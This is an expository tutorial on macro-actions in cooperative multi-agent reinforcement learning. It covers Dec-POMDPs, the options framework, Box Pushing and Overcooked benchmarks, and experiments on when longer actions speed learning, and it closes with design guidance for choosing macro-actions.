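# Macro-actions and primitive actions in multi-agent reinforcement learning: when longer actions help agents coordinate

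## What macro-actions are and how a team of agents learns

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots or game characters, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. In the cooperative form, they all share one reward. Most methods have every agent choose a new action at each shared time step, such as moving forward one grid cell, turning left or staying put. These are primitive actions, which last exactly one time step. A macro-action is a routine that lasts longer. For example, an agent that chooses "go to the box" follows that routine for as many steps as the walk takes, and chooses again only when the routine ends.

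Longer actions reduce the number of decisions a team has to learn, but they also create a timing problem that a single agent doesn't have. Walks differ in length, so the agents' macro-actions end at different times, and one robot may have to choose its next action while its partner is still halfway across the room. Researchers call this asynchronous execution, and much of the theory of macro-actions for teams deals with it.

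### Learning from reward

A single agent acts in discrete time steps. At step $t$, it perceives the state $s_t$ of its environment and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward $r_t$. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of choosing each available action in each state.

A good policy earns a lot of reward over time, with distant rewards counting for less than near ones. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With $\gamma = 0.98$ a reward ten steps away keeps about 82 per cent of its face value, and a reward a hundred steps away about 13 per cent. The value function adds all this up for each starting state:

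$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left( r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \mid s_t = s \right)$$

Everything after the first term is the same kind of sum, starting one step later and multiplied by $\gamma$. So the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation, and it lets an agent learn before an episode (one run of the task from start to finish) ends. After each step, the agent adds the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the state it reached, then moves its estimate for the state it left part of the way towards that total.

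Two families of methods build on this, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) explains both in full. Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state, moves it towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ after each step, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) and a separate estimate of future reward (the critic), and use the critic's errors to adjust the policy. "Deep" versions of either replace the table of estimates with a neural network.

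### Several agents, each with a partial view

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions and a set of observations. At every step, each agent chooses an action on its own. Their combined action $\vec{a}$ moves the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, \vec{a})$ and gives the team a single shared reward $R(s, \vec{a})$. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may be noisy and usually covers only part of the environment. The model also specifies how each episode starts and either a horizon (the number of steps until it stops) or a discount factor.

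No agent sees the state or its teammates' actions and observations, so each agent has to act on its history, the record of its own actions and observations so far. Deep methods usually carry this record in a recurrent network, a neural network with a memory. A single agent that sees only part of the state could summarize its history as a belief, a probability for each possible state. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that a team member cannot do the same, because the calculation would also require everyone else's history. The shared reward creates a further problem called credit assignment, which is that an agent receiving the reward cannot directly tell whose action earned it or when that action was taken.

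The Box Pushing task shows all of this on a small scale. In *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2007) wanted a harder benchmark than the toy problems of the time. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* describes their grid as four cells by three, with 100 states, where a robot's attempts to move succeed nine times in ten. Researchers still use the task, and *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) analyses policies for it step by step.

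Xiao, Hoffman and Amato (2019), in *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, enlarged the grid to as much as 30 by 30 cells and wrote a version with macro-actions. In their version, two robots share the grid with two small boxes and one big box, and a goal area lies along the northern side. Each robot has four primitive actions, which are to move forward, turn left, turn right and stay. A robot that faces a small box and moves forward pushes it one cell. The big box moves only if both robots face it from neighbouring cells and move forward in the same step. Boxes move only north. The team receives a reward of 10 for a small box in the goal area and 100 for the big box. It loses 0.1 every step, and 5 when a robot hits the boundary or pushes the big box alone. Each robot sees only the cell directly in front of it, which may be empty or contain its teammate, the boundary,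 a small box or the big box.

The episode ends as soon as a box reaches the goal, so the robots cannot deliver a small box and then return for the big one. A pair that pushes only the small boxes earns at most 20.

Robots that learn by trial and error might settle for less than the big box because their early experience with it is mostly bad. Suppose both robots already stand in front of it and choose among their four actions at random. Of the sixteen combinations, one moves the box, and six have a single robot pushing alone, which brings a penalty of 5. In practice, the robots also need additional steps to find their way to the box.

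The number of possible policies is daunting too. An agent with $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ possible observations, acting for $H$ steps, has

$$|A|^{\,(|O|^{H}-1)/(|O|-1)}$$

deterministic policies, because it needs an action for every history it might meet. In Box Pushing a horizon of five steps gives each robot 781 histories and the pair about $10^{940}$ joint policies. Five steps may not even bring a robot to the box. Learning methods never search this space exhaustively, but the formula shows where the trouble comes from: the number of decisions sits in an exponent of an exponent.

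### The three parts of a macro-action

The formal idea comes from single-agent work. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, a course of action with three components, and a macro-action $m$ has the same three:

$$m = \langle I_m, \pi_m, \beta_m \rangle$$

The initiation set $I_m$ contains the situations in which the agent may start $m$. The low-level policy $\pi_m$ picks the primitive actions while $m$ runs. The termination condition $\beta_m$ gives the probability, at each step, that $m$ ends. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a robot docks with its battery charger. The robot may start docking wherever the charger is in sight, a controller steers it in, and the routine ends when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger.

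A macro-action can be as short as one step. Any primitive action $a$ becomes a one-step macro-action if it remains available wherever it was allowed before, the low-level policy always picks $a$, and the termination probability is 1 everywhere. The same set can therefore contain both primitive and longer actions, as the Box Pushing set of Xiao and colleagues does.

| Macro-action | What the robot does | When it ends |
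|---|---|---|
| Turn left, Turn right, Stay | The same as the primitive action | After one step |
| Move to small box (either one) | Walks to the cell below that box | When it faces the box |
| Move to big box (either side) | Walks to one of the two cells below the big box | When it faces the box |
| Push | Keeps moving forward | When it touches the boundary, hits the big box alone or brings a box to the goal |

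That makes eight choices in this task, compared with four in the primitive version, but a robot using macro-actions chooses less often. Three macro-actions can take a robot from its starting cell to the goal. If each robot chooses among eight options three times, with five possible observations after each choice, the pair has at most about $10^{56}$ joint policies, compared with $10^{940}$ for five primitive steps.

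The table also shows that the macro-actions handle the walking but leave the robots to learn how to coordinate their pushes. If a robot reaches the big box first and pushes it alone, the macro-action ends with a penalty of 5. The robot has to wait for its partner, but it cannot see whether the partner has arrived because the big box fills its view. It can turn to look at the neighbouring cell and turn back, which takes two steps, or learn from experience how long to wait.

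Amato and colleagues concentrate on macro-actions whose three parts depend only on what the agent can observe, so that a robot can complete any macro-action without data from the other robots' sensors. Coordination then happens only when agents choose their macro-actions. In *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Tan and Amato (2022) assume that the macro-actions already exist, because real robots usually come with controllers for navigation and manipulation, and because ordinary reinforcement learning also takes its primitive actions as given. This assumption is reasonable for a warehouse robot, but less so for a new task where nobody knows which macro-actions will be useful.

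### The value of an action that takes several steps

An agent that commits itself to a macro-action needs to know what the commitment is worth. Suppose the macro-action starts at step $t$ and runs for $\tau$ steps. Its value has two parts, the discounted reward that arrives while it runs and the discounted value of the situation in which it ends:

$$Q(s_t, m) = \mathbb{E}\left( r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{\tau-1} r_{t+\tau-1} + \gamma^{\tau} V(s_{t+\tau}) \right)$$

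The duration $\tau$ is usually random because a robot may slip or find its way blocked, so the expectation averages over possible durations as well as possible outcomes. A primitive action has $\tau = 1$, so the sum of rewards has a single term, $\gamma^{\tau}$ becomes $\gamma$, and the equation reduces to the ordinary one-step form, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. A team member cannot see the state, so its history replaces $s$, and the equation otherwise stays the same.

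This example applies the equation to the Box Pushing rewards with $\gamma = 0.98$, the discount factor that Xiao, Hoffman and Amato used for this task. If both robots start pushing the big box together five steps from the goal, they receive a penalty of 0.1 at each step and a reward of 100 on the last. Push is therefore worth $0.98^4 \times 100$ minus about 0.48, or about 91.8. Before that, both robots walk six steps to the box, with discounted step penalties of about 0.57. Since $0.98^6$ is about 0.886, Move to big box is worth $0.886 \times 91.8 - 0.57$, or about 80.7, when they set off. Working through the same eleven steps one primitive action at a time gives exactly the same value, but it takes eleven applications of the equation to propagate the reward back to the start, instead of two with macro-actions.

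The exponent on $\gamma$ matters because a program that discounted by a single $\gamma$ per macro-action, whatever its length, would overvalue long actions. It would compute a value of about 89 for the six-step walk instead of 80.7, and the error would grow with the distance.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the faster spread of value on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They compared planning with single-cell moves and planning with "hallway options", each of which takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. When the goal was a hallway cell, single-cell moves extended the region with accurate values by one cell per round of updates, while hallway options gave every cell an accurate value after two rounds. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could no longer solve the task completely, because none of them ends there. Planning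 with both kinds of action worked, slowly at first and then quickly once the values had reached the nearest hallway. The speed-up therefore depended on where the macro-actions ended.

### Macro-actions in a team

The value equation above has one $\tau$, but a team has several because each agent's macro-action can last a different length of time. Amato and colleagues regard this lack of common end points as the core technical difficulty in extending options to teams. To address it, they define the MacDec-POMDP, which keeps the underlying Dec-POMDP unchanged and gives each agent a set of macro-actions, a set of macro-observations, and a function $Z_i(z \mid m, s')$, the probability that agent $i$ receives macro-observation $z$ when its macro-action $m$ ends in state $s'$.

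An agent in this model keeps two records. The low-level record holds primitive actions and observations and grows at every time step. The agent uses it to choose primitive actions during a macro-action and to determine when the macro-action should stop. This record also lets a macro-action time out after, for example, ten steps, whether or not it has succeeded, which would be impossible if termination depended only on the current state. The high-level record holds macro-actions and macro-observations and grows only when a macro-action ends. The agent's high-level policy, $\Psi_i$, maps the high-level record to a probability for each macro-action the agent might start next.

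The designer chooses what a macro-observation contains. It may include only the event that ended the macro-action, such as the robot entering a certain office, or everything the robot saw on the way. Including less discards information that might help the agent coordinate, while including more gives the agent more to learn from but can make its high-level policy harder to learn. Amato and colleagues leave the best choice as an open problem.

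With two agents, each agent's macro-action supplies a primitive action at each time step, and the two primitive actions together change the environment's state and earn a reward. Each macro-action then ends with a probability given by its termination condition, $\beta_1$ for agent 1 and $\beta_2$ for agent 2. Both end with probability $\beta_1\beta_2$, only agent 1's with probability $\beta_1(1-\beta_2)$, only agent 2's with probability $(1-\beta_1)\beta_2$, and neither with probability $(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)$. If an agent's macro-action has ended, the agent receives its macro-observation and chooses a new macro-action; otherwise, it continues the current one. Any step at which at least one agent chooses is a decision point.

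The joint macro-action is the combination of macro-actions that the agents are running at a given moment. By convention, it ends as soon as any agent finishes its own macro-action. If one robot is six steps from the big box and its partner is two, the joint macro-action ends in two steps, but the first robot's own macro-action ends in six. Both durations are correct, so the definition of a learning method must specify which one it uses.

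A team using macro-actions still seeks to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards over primitive time steps, so a long macro-action uses up the horizon just as a sequence of primitive actions would. But the available macro-actions limit which policies the team can follow. Amato and colleagues call the best joint policy within these limits "hierarchically optimal", and it may be worse than the best policy built from primitive actions. Adding every primitive action to the set, with the original observations, closes this gap. They note that this rarely makes sense, because planning then becomes at least as hard as it was with primitive actions alone.

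### Three ways to train

Researchers distinguish three training arrangements by who has which information and when, and all three work with primitive actions or macro-actions.

In decentralised training, each agent learns from its own observations and actions and the shared reward, so any single-agent method can be used. The drawback is non-stationarity, which arises because the teammates are learning too. From one agent's viewpoint, the environment keeps changing for reasons it cannot observe.

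In fully centralised training, one learner receives all agents' information and controls them all, both during training and when the team is deployed. This allows the closest coordination, but it depends on good communication, and the number of joint choices grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each robot has four actions, two robots have 16 joint choices and five have 1,024.

Centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) uses information from all agents during training, often through a critic that receives all of it. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. CTDE requires a separate training phase in which all agents' information is available, typically in a simulator.

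### Where the idea came from

In an early example from robot soccer, *A Layered Approach to Learning Client Behaviors in the RoboCup*, Stone and Veloso (1998) trained simulated players to control the ball, then built on that skill to train one that involved several players. Stone's 1998 doctoral thesis developed this "layered learning" at length. In 1999, Sutton, Precup and Singh published the options framework for single agents that can fully observe their surroundings. In 2001, Makar and colleagues gave cooperating agents a shared hierarchy of tasks and had them consider one another's choices only at certain subtasks near the top of the hierarchy.

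According to Amato's history of the field, a common lesson of the early multi-agent work was that agents coordinate more easily at an abstract level. Stone had also argued that agents cannot count on making decisions at the same time. In 2014, Amato, Konidaris and Kaelbling provided the first formal model of long actions for agents with partial views and no central controller, in *Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*. A longer journal version followed in 2019. Their algorithms were planners, which need a model or a simulator of the task to evaluate candidate policies.

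In 2019, Xiao, Hoffman and Amato brought neural networks to the MacDec-POMDP by adapting deep Q-learning for both decentralised and fully centralised training. Actor-critic methods for all three arrangements followed in 2022. More recent work builds on the same foundations. *ToMacVF* (2025) trains the high-level policies but not the low-level ones, as most earlier methods did. *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* (2025) also finds the macro-actions themselves, which those earlier methods left to the designer.

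## Deciding whether a task calls for macro-actions

Macro-actions can speed up learning for several reasons, and only some of them may apply to a given task. Even a single agent can benefit, because it makes fewer decisions per episode, covers more ground when it explores, and needs fewer updates to carry a reward back to its early decisions. A team may also coordinate more easily. Researchers have measured the single-agent effects in isolation, and in some tasks longer actions made learning slower. For teams, they have mostly compared whole systems rather than measuring each effect separately, so support for the team-specific benefits comes largely from argument.

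### Fewer decisions

An agent that has to get a long run of choices right by luck rarely does. Box Pushing, in which two robots earn the large reward only by pushing a big box together, shows how quickly the odds fall. Suppose that ten steps are enough to walk to the box and push it to the goal, that moves never fail, and that we name one sequence of ten actions per robot that succeeds. Each robot has 4 primitive actions. If both choose at random, the chance that they produce exactly this joint sequence is

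$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{2 \times 10} = 4^{-20} \approx 9.1 \times 10^{-13}$$

or about 9 in 10 trillion. With the 8 macro-actions that Xiao and colleagues wrote for the task, each robot needs only two correct decisions, which are to move to its own side of the big box and then to push. The chance of that joint sequence is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^{2 \times 2} = \tfrac{1}{4096}$$

These figures are not success rates, because many other sequences also succeed. For example, a robot with primitive actions can turn left and back again on the way, and robots with macro-actions can swap sides. Episodes also last longer than ten steps, which gives the team more attempts. The macro-action sequence works only if both robots reach the box in the same step. Otherwise, the first one to arrive will push alone.

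The same arithmetic gives a rough break-even point. If an agent needs $H$ primitive steps with $|A|$ actions to choose from, or $k$ decisions with $|M|$ macro-actions, the macro-action sequence is the likelier one when

$$k \log |M| < H \log |A|$$

The number of agents cancels out. With 8 macro-actions and 4 primitive actions, the condition becomes $3k < 2H$, so macro-actions have the advantage in a ten-step task if each robot needs at most six decisions. Doubling the number of available actions then offsets only part of the benefit of a shorter sequence.

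### Exploration that covers more ground

An agent that picks primitive actions at random keeps undoing them. On an open grid, a Box Pushing robot that chooses evenly among its four actions moves forward only a quarter of the time, and its turns soon randomize its heading. Its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start after $n$ steps is $\sqrt{n/2}$, or about 7 cells after 100 steps. It needs about 450 steps to reach a typical distance of 15 cells, half the width of the largest grid that Xiao and colleagues used. A robot that chooses the macro-action of moving to the big box covers those 15 cells with one decision, in little more than 15 steps.

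McGovern, Precup and colleagues (1998) studied this effect in *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, using a simulated robot that searched for food in two rooms joined by a door. They had the robot act at random for 100,000 steps, first with primitive actions only and then with two options, or macro-actions, added. One option turned the robot towards the door and the other drove it forward until it met a wall. With the options, the robot crossed between the rooms more often and travelled at high speed more often.

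### Rewards that reach early decisions sooner

If each update carries a reward back by one decision, the reward in the ten-step Box Pushing example takes ten updates to reach the first decision with primitive actions and two with macro-actions. Macro-actions also change which places an agent visits, so an experiment on this effect has to hold the agent's behaviour fixed. McGovern, Sutton and Fagg (1997), in *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, ran such an experiment on an empty grid. Their agent wandered at random, using both one-cell moves and macro-actions that ran in a straight line to the wall. They applied two learning rules to the same walk, one that updated the values of both kinds of action and one that updated only the one-cell moves. After the agent had reached the goal three times, the first rule had produced a route from the start to the goal, while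 the second had given a non-zero value to only three cells.

In *Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, McGovern and Sutton (1998) separately measured how macro-actions affect exploration and value estimates, using grid worlds and a simulated robot task. Both effects were significant, and the effect on value estimates was larger. They also tried eligibility traces, which pass each reward back to recently visited states without using longer actions. Value estimates reached their correct levels faster with traces than with macro-actions, but the agent still found the best policy sooner with macro-actions.

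### What a team gains

Some rewards require two agents to be in the right places at the same time. If random wandering spread each Box Pushing robot evenly over the 900 cells of the largest grid, the pair would occupy the two cells below the big box in roughly 1 step out of 405,000, and both would still have to be facing it. Two of the eight macro-actions lead to the big box, so robots that choose among the eight at random have a 1 in 32 chance of heading for opposite sides of it on their first decision. If they arrive at different times, the first only has to wait for the second.

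The Capture Target task is similar. Two robots earn a reward only if both reach a moving target in the same step, and each has just two macro-actions, one that heads for the target's last observed position and one that stays put for a step. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the task becomes quite simple with these macro-actions. In both tasks, a good part of the advantage comes from the designer telling the robots where to meet, which is possible only if the designer knows where they should meet.

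Teams with macro-actions got higher returns than teams with primitive actions in these tasks. But Xiao and colleagues compared the returns of complete systems, so we can't tell from their comparison how much of the difference came from agents meeting more often and how much from shorter decision sequences or values propagating faster.

A committed teammate may also be easier to predict. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes*, Menda, Chen and colleagues (2017) give the example of two aircraft that can each fly to one of two locations or stay where they are. They earn a small reward if they fly to different locations, but if they fly to the same one they may collide and receive a large penalty. When they choose locations simultaneously and at random, they collide half the time, so the safe policy is for both to stay put. When one chooses first and the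 other can observe that choice, the second takes the free location.

The example depends on both the commitment and the observation. A Box Pushing robot sees only the cell in front of it, so it can't make use of the fact that its partner is on the way to the big box. Menda and colleagues used the example to argue for simulators that preserve the order of events, and their experiments tested those simulators, not whether commitment makes teammates more predictable. They also argued that macro-actions make credit assignment easier, because a team can trace the reward for putting out a fire to the decision to fight it together instead of to a long series of steering commands. That is plausible, but they did not isolate this effect either.

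### Coordinating over subtasks

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh, 2001) had already tested the idea that agents should coordinate over subtasks instead of single moves, using the shared hierarchy of subtasks mentioned earlier. *Hierarchical multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mahadevan and Makar, 2006) extended the method and called it Cooperative HRL.

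Their simplest example has two robots that collect trash from two cans in an office and carry it to a dump. The top of the hierarchy has two subtasks, one for collecting from each can. Each uses smaller navigation subtasks plus the actions Pick and Put, and navigation uses three actions: find a wall, align with it and follow it. A robot learns the value of collecting from each can given what its teammate is doing, but below this top level it ignores its teammate.

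This leaves two subtasks per robot, so there are four combinations to learn about, compared with 25 combinations of the five lowest-level actions. The designer can also leave irrelevant information out of what a robot observes during each subtask, such as the state of the cans when it is on its way to the dump. Whatever the robot learns about reaching the dump applies to both collecting subtasks. Unlike the robots of Xiao and colleagues, which came with finished routines, these robots simultaneously learned how to perform the subtasks, what order to do them in and how to divide them up.

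The larger test was a scheduling problem with four automated guided vehicles, which carry material from a warehouse to assembly stations and bring finished assemblies back. The 2001 work compared the cooperative agents with flat learners (agents without a hierarchy), a single hierarchical agent, and "selfish" agents that had the hierarchy but learned independently. The cooperative agents did considerably better than the selfish ones and also outperformed three rules that industry uses for these vehicles: first come first served, highest queue first, and nearest station first.

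The comparison with the selfish agents supports coordinating at the top level, because both groups used a hierarchy and differed in whether they considered their teammates' subtasks. Flat learners also lack the hierarchy, the simplified observations and the shared subtasks, so a comparison with them can't isolate how much the team gains by coordinating over subtasks.

Coordination of this kind requires each agent to know which subtasks its teammates are performing. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues therefore added a version in which an agent first decides whether that information is worth obtaining, and tested it on a taxi problem with several agents. The method also relies on interactions below the top level being unimportant, which is mostly true in trash collection. In Box Pushing, however, two robots that have agreed on the big box still fail if one starts to push a step early.

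### What longer actions cost

An agent reacts late to changes that happen during a macro-action. If something changes at a random moment during a walk of $\ell$ steps, the agent can't respond until the walk ends, on average about $\ell/2$ steps later. A bad choice also lasts longer. In the simulated warehouse that Xiao and colleagues built, a robot arm searches for tools and lays them in two waiting spots on a table. If it starts a search while both spots are full, it freezes for six steps, and the team loses 1 point per step. Letting agents interrupt a running macro-action reduces this problem but makes the system more complicated.

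An agent restricted to macro-actions also cannot express some policies. McGovern, Precup and colleagues gave an agent seven landmarks in an open space and an option for travelling to each. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, about 41 per cent more than the 425 steps of the best route using primitive movements. When the agent could abandon a landmark before reaching it and cut the corner, the route fell to 474 steps. The Box Pushing macro-actions have the same limit: they include single turns but no single step forward, so a robot cannot choose to stop halfway to a box.

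A larger set of actions gives an agent more to learn, because it has to try each action and estimate its value. If two robots each go from four choices to eight, the number of joint choices rises from 16 to 64. Automatic discovery methods can enlarge the set further. *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* notes that one well-known family of these methods yields twice as many options as the task has states.

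The least obvious drawback of macro-actions is that they bias exploration toward the places where they end. This helps if the reward is near those places and hurts if it is not. McGovern, Sutton and Fagg showed both effects in an empty grid. When the goal was on the top edge, an agent with macro-actions that ran to the wall learned much faster than one without them. When they moved the goal to the centre, the same macro-actions slowed learning. In a random walk without a goal, the agent with only one-cell moves visited all cells about equally often, while the agent that also had macro-actions spent most of its time along the edges.

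They then tried grids with randomly placed obstacles, using macro-actions that lasted five steps or until the agent met an obstacle. On average, the agent learned faster with these macro-actions. Only two grids caused trouble. In both, the only way to the goal was a single narrow path through the obstacles, and macro-actions alone could not get the agent close to the goal.

### How options made learning slower

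Results with macro-actions in the late 1990s were mostly encouraging. In *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Randlov (1998) built macro-actions during learning from pairs of actions that had earned rewards in succession. They roughly halved the learning time for riding a simulated bicycle and for driving round a race track, and cut it to a fifth in one grid world. The method did not work in a task where a car has to climb a hill.

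Ten years later, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, asked where such gains came from. They used the four-room grid on which Sutton and colleagues had demonstrated options, a setting that seems ideal for options. The agent started in the upper-left room and received a reward of 1 at a goal near the lower-right corner. It had four one-cell moves, each working as intended 80 per cent of the time, and four options, one leading to each doorway from anywhere on the grid. Jong and colleagues averaged each result over 50 runs.

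The agent that had all four options from the beginning learned more slowly than the agent with none, even though its options were perfect and it kept every primitive move. Until it first found the goal, it had no reason to prefer any action, so it chose at random. Each time it picked an option in the last room, the option carried it back to a doorway, at least five steps from the goal. Ignoring moves that go astray, the chance of randomly making five particular moves in a row is 1 in 1,024 with four actions to choose from and 1 in 32,768 with eight.

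Either of two small changes removed the problem. One agent received its options only after 20 episodes, when it already knew roughly where the goal was. Another had them from the start but could not use them in the room with the goal. Both learned faster than the agent without options. Both changes limited when or where the agent could use an option, whereas the usual instinct is to make a routine as general as possible.

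Jong and colleagues also found that a simpler technique, experience replay, could account for some earlier successes with options. Experience replay means storing past steps and learning from them repeatedly. Many researchers had used it to learn the policies of options they added partway through learning. When Jong and colleagues compared this procedure with an agent that used the same number of replay updates but created no options, the two improved equally. Replay is now a standard part of deep Q-learning, so a modern agent with primitive actions already has this advantage.

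Their third result concerns agents that explore systematically because they start with high estimates for every action. Such an agent keeps trying unfamiliar actions until experience lowers those estimates. Options made no difference to its learning speed, even when one led straight to the goal, because the agent still had to try every primitive move in every cell before ruling it out.

Removing primitive moves where the agent didn't need them did help. An agent that used only options outside the last room and only primitive moves inside it learned very quickly. It had to choose options in no more than four places and moves in 24 of the grid's 104 cells. Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (1998), in *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, had earlier proposed planning with macro-actions alone because this likewise leaves far fewer states to consider. Macro-actions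 can therefore help much more when they replace primitive actions than when they are added to them, provided the agent can still reach the goal.

### How much of the benefit is exploration

These experiments used small grids and tables of values. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) returned to the question in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, using neural networks and a simulated four-legged robot that had to walk through mazes and push blocks. In their best hierarchical method, a high-level policy chose a target position every ten steps and a low-level policy learned to walk there. Hierarchical agents performed well on these tasks, while flat agents made almost no progress in 10 million steps.

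Nachum and colleagues first varied the ten-step interval separately for learning and for gathering experience. For learning, all intervals longer than one step worked about equally well. For gathering experience, longer intervals gave better results in three of the four tasks, but even with an interval of one step, the hierarchical agent did much better than the flat ones.

They then trained a flat agent alongside the hierarchical one. It chose individual joint movements, but 30 per cent of its training data came from the hierarchical agent's experience. If the high-level actions themselves made learning easier, this agent should have lagged behind. It matched the hierarchical agent on three tasks and came slightly below it on the fourth, provided that it used multi-step returns. These replace the usual one-step target with

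$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n}, a')$$

The target has the same form as the value of a macro-action that lasts $n$ steps, but the agent still chooses a primitive action at every step. In these experiments $n = 3$ worked best. Multi-step returns alone were not enough, since a flat agent that used them but gathered all its own experience made almost no progress.

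Nachum and colleagues tested the remaining explanation, exploration, by giving flat agents two ways to explore persistently. One agent periodically switched between a policy that pursued the reward and another that walked to randomly chosen positions. The other trained five policies on the same task and picked one at random for each interval. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on all but one of the tasks, and holding a policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

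This conclusion is compatible with McGovern and Sutton's finding that faster value propagation was the larger effect, although the two seem to conflict. Multi-step returns supply much of the faster propagation, so once an agent without macro-actions has them, better exploration is the main advantage that macro-actions can add. The tasks matter too, because a random walk soon finds the goal on a small empty grid but makes almost no progress with a four-legged robot in a maze.

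Later theoretical work supports this. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) showed that in tasks with rare rewards and no randomness, skills (another name for longer actions) help less when solutions are less compressible, which roughly means that they contain fewer stretches that a small set of skills could replace. The paper's further results suggest that skills help more with exploration.

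The experiments of Nachum and colleagues have two limits for someone designing a team of agents. They used single agents, so they don't show whether persistent exploration is enough when two agents have to persist in compatible directions at the same time. Their hierarchical agents also had to learn the low-level policies from scratch, whereas a macro-action with a working controller gives the agent a skill it would otherwise have to learn.

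### Tests to apply before building anything

A designer can check most of these conditions on paper by writing out one successful episode in primitive actions and again in the proposed macro-actions, then putting the counts into the break-even formula. For Box Pushing with ten steps, $3k = 6$ is far below $2H = 20$. On a very small grid where the whole task takes four steps, $3k = 6$ is close to $2H = 8$, and macro-actions hardly shorten the search. The designer should also repeat the exercise from several starting positions. If the same stretches recur, such as walking to a box, a few macro-actions will cover most of the task, but they probably won't if every episode looks different.

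The next step is to mark on a map where each macro-action ends and where the team earns its rewards. These places should coincide or lie a few primitive moves apart. If the goal's location changes between episodes, the agents need either a macro-action that follows the goal, as in Capture Target, or primitive moves in the area where the goal may appear. The designer can also use the map to find macro-actions that would take an agent away when it has nearly finished, and forbid them when an agent is near the goal. This change fixed the problem with the options in the four-room grid.

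The written-out episodes can also be used to measure how much is lost when macro-actions rule out some policies. The loss is the difference in time steps between the best plan that uses only macro-actions and the best unrestricted plan. Faster learning easily justifies a difference of 2 per cent but may not justify one of 41 per cent, as in the landmark example. If the difference is large, shorter macro-actions or additional end points will reduce it.

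Reaction time needs a separate estimate, based on what could change during the longest macro-action and how much the team would lose if the agent noticed only at the end. A robot on a 15-step walk to a box loses little by not checking for changes on the way, because boxes stay where they are. A robot chasing a target that moves at every step would lose a great deal, which is why the Capture Target macro-action keeps updating its destination as it runs.

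A designer can judge whether macro-actions suit a team by listing the moments at which agents depend on one another and what each agent would need to know then. If agents need to know only which subtask a teammate has chosen, or whether it has arrived, they can coordinate when they choose their next macro-action. But two robots carrying a long table round a corner must each respond to the other's movement at every step. That coordination would take place inside the macro-actions, where agents with fixed, separate controllers cannot learn it.

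If a simulator of the task already exists, a quick test is to let agents choose primitive actions at random for a few thousand episodes and count how often they earn the reward that matters. If they earn it regularly, exploration is not the obstacle, and a primitive-action learner with experience replay and multi-step returns may be enough. If they never earn it, the designer can try having each agent repeat each exploratory action for several steps before concluding that the task calls for macro-actions.

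Finally, the decision depends on who provides the low-level policies. If a warehouse robot already has a navigation controller, giving it macro-actions takes little extra work. In a task without such controllers, someone has to write the policies or the agents have to learn them, and the comparison with primitive actions should include any training episodes used for that learning.

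## Writing a set of macro-actions by hand

Even when a robot can navigate and grasp, a designer must decide where one macro-action ends and the next begins, and what the robot observes in between. These decisions determine which policies the team can learn and how hard those policies are to find.

### The salad task

Overcooked tasks are named after a video game in which players cook together. In the version that Xiao and colleagues built for their 2022 actor-critic experiments, three agents share a 7 by 7 grid with a tomato, a lettuce, an onion, two plates, two cutting boards and a delivery cell. The team has to chop all three vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. The agents aren't given the recipe and have to learn it from the rewards. They receive a reward of 10 for chopping a vegetable and 200 for delivering the right salad. Delivering anything else brings a penalty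 of 5 and sends the item back to where it started. There is also a penalty of 0.1 for each time step, and an episode ends with a correct delivery or after 200 steps.

The five primitive actions are up, down, left, right and stay. An agent handles an object by moving against it. For example, moving against the tomato picks it up, and chopping takes three moves against a cutting board. Each agent sees a 5 by 5 square centred on itself and knows where every item started.

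### Choosing the subtasks and their length

Xiao and colleagues wrote one macro-action for each item an agent might fetch and each place it might go, plus one for chopping. These nine macro-actions and the five primitive actions make 14 in total. A second layout, which has a wall in the middle, adds a fifteenth action, Go-Counter, for placing or picking up items at the central cell.

None of these actions contains the recipe. A macro-action called "make the salad" would leave the agents nothing to learn. One called "prepare the tomato", which fetched, carried and chopped it, would make one agent do all three jobs. With separate actions, one agent can bring the tomato and another can chop it. The efficient solution in the walled layout divides the work in this way, with the agent on the right transporting items while the two on the left prepare the salad.

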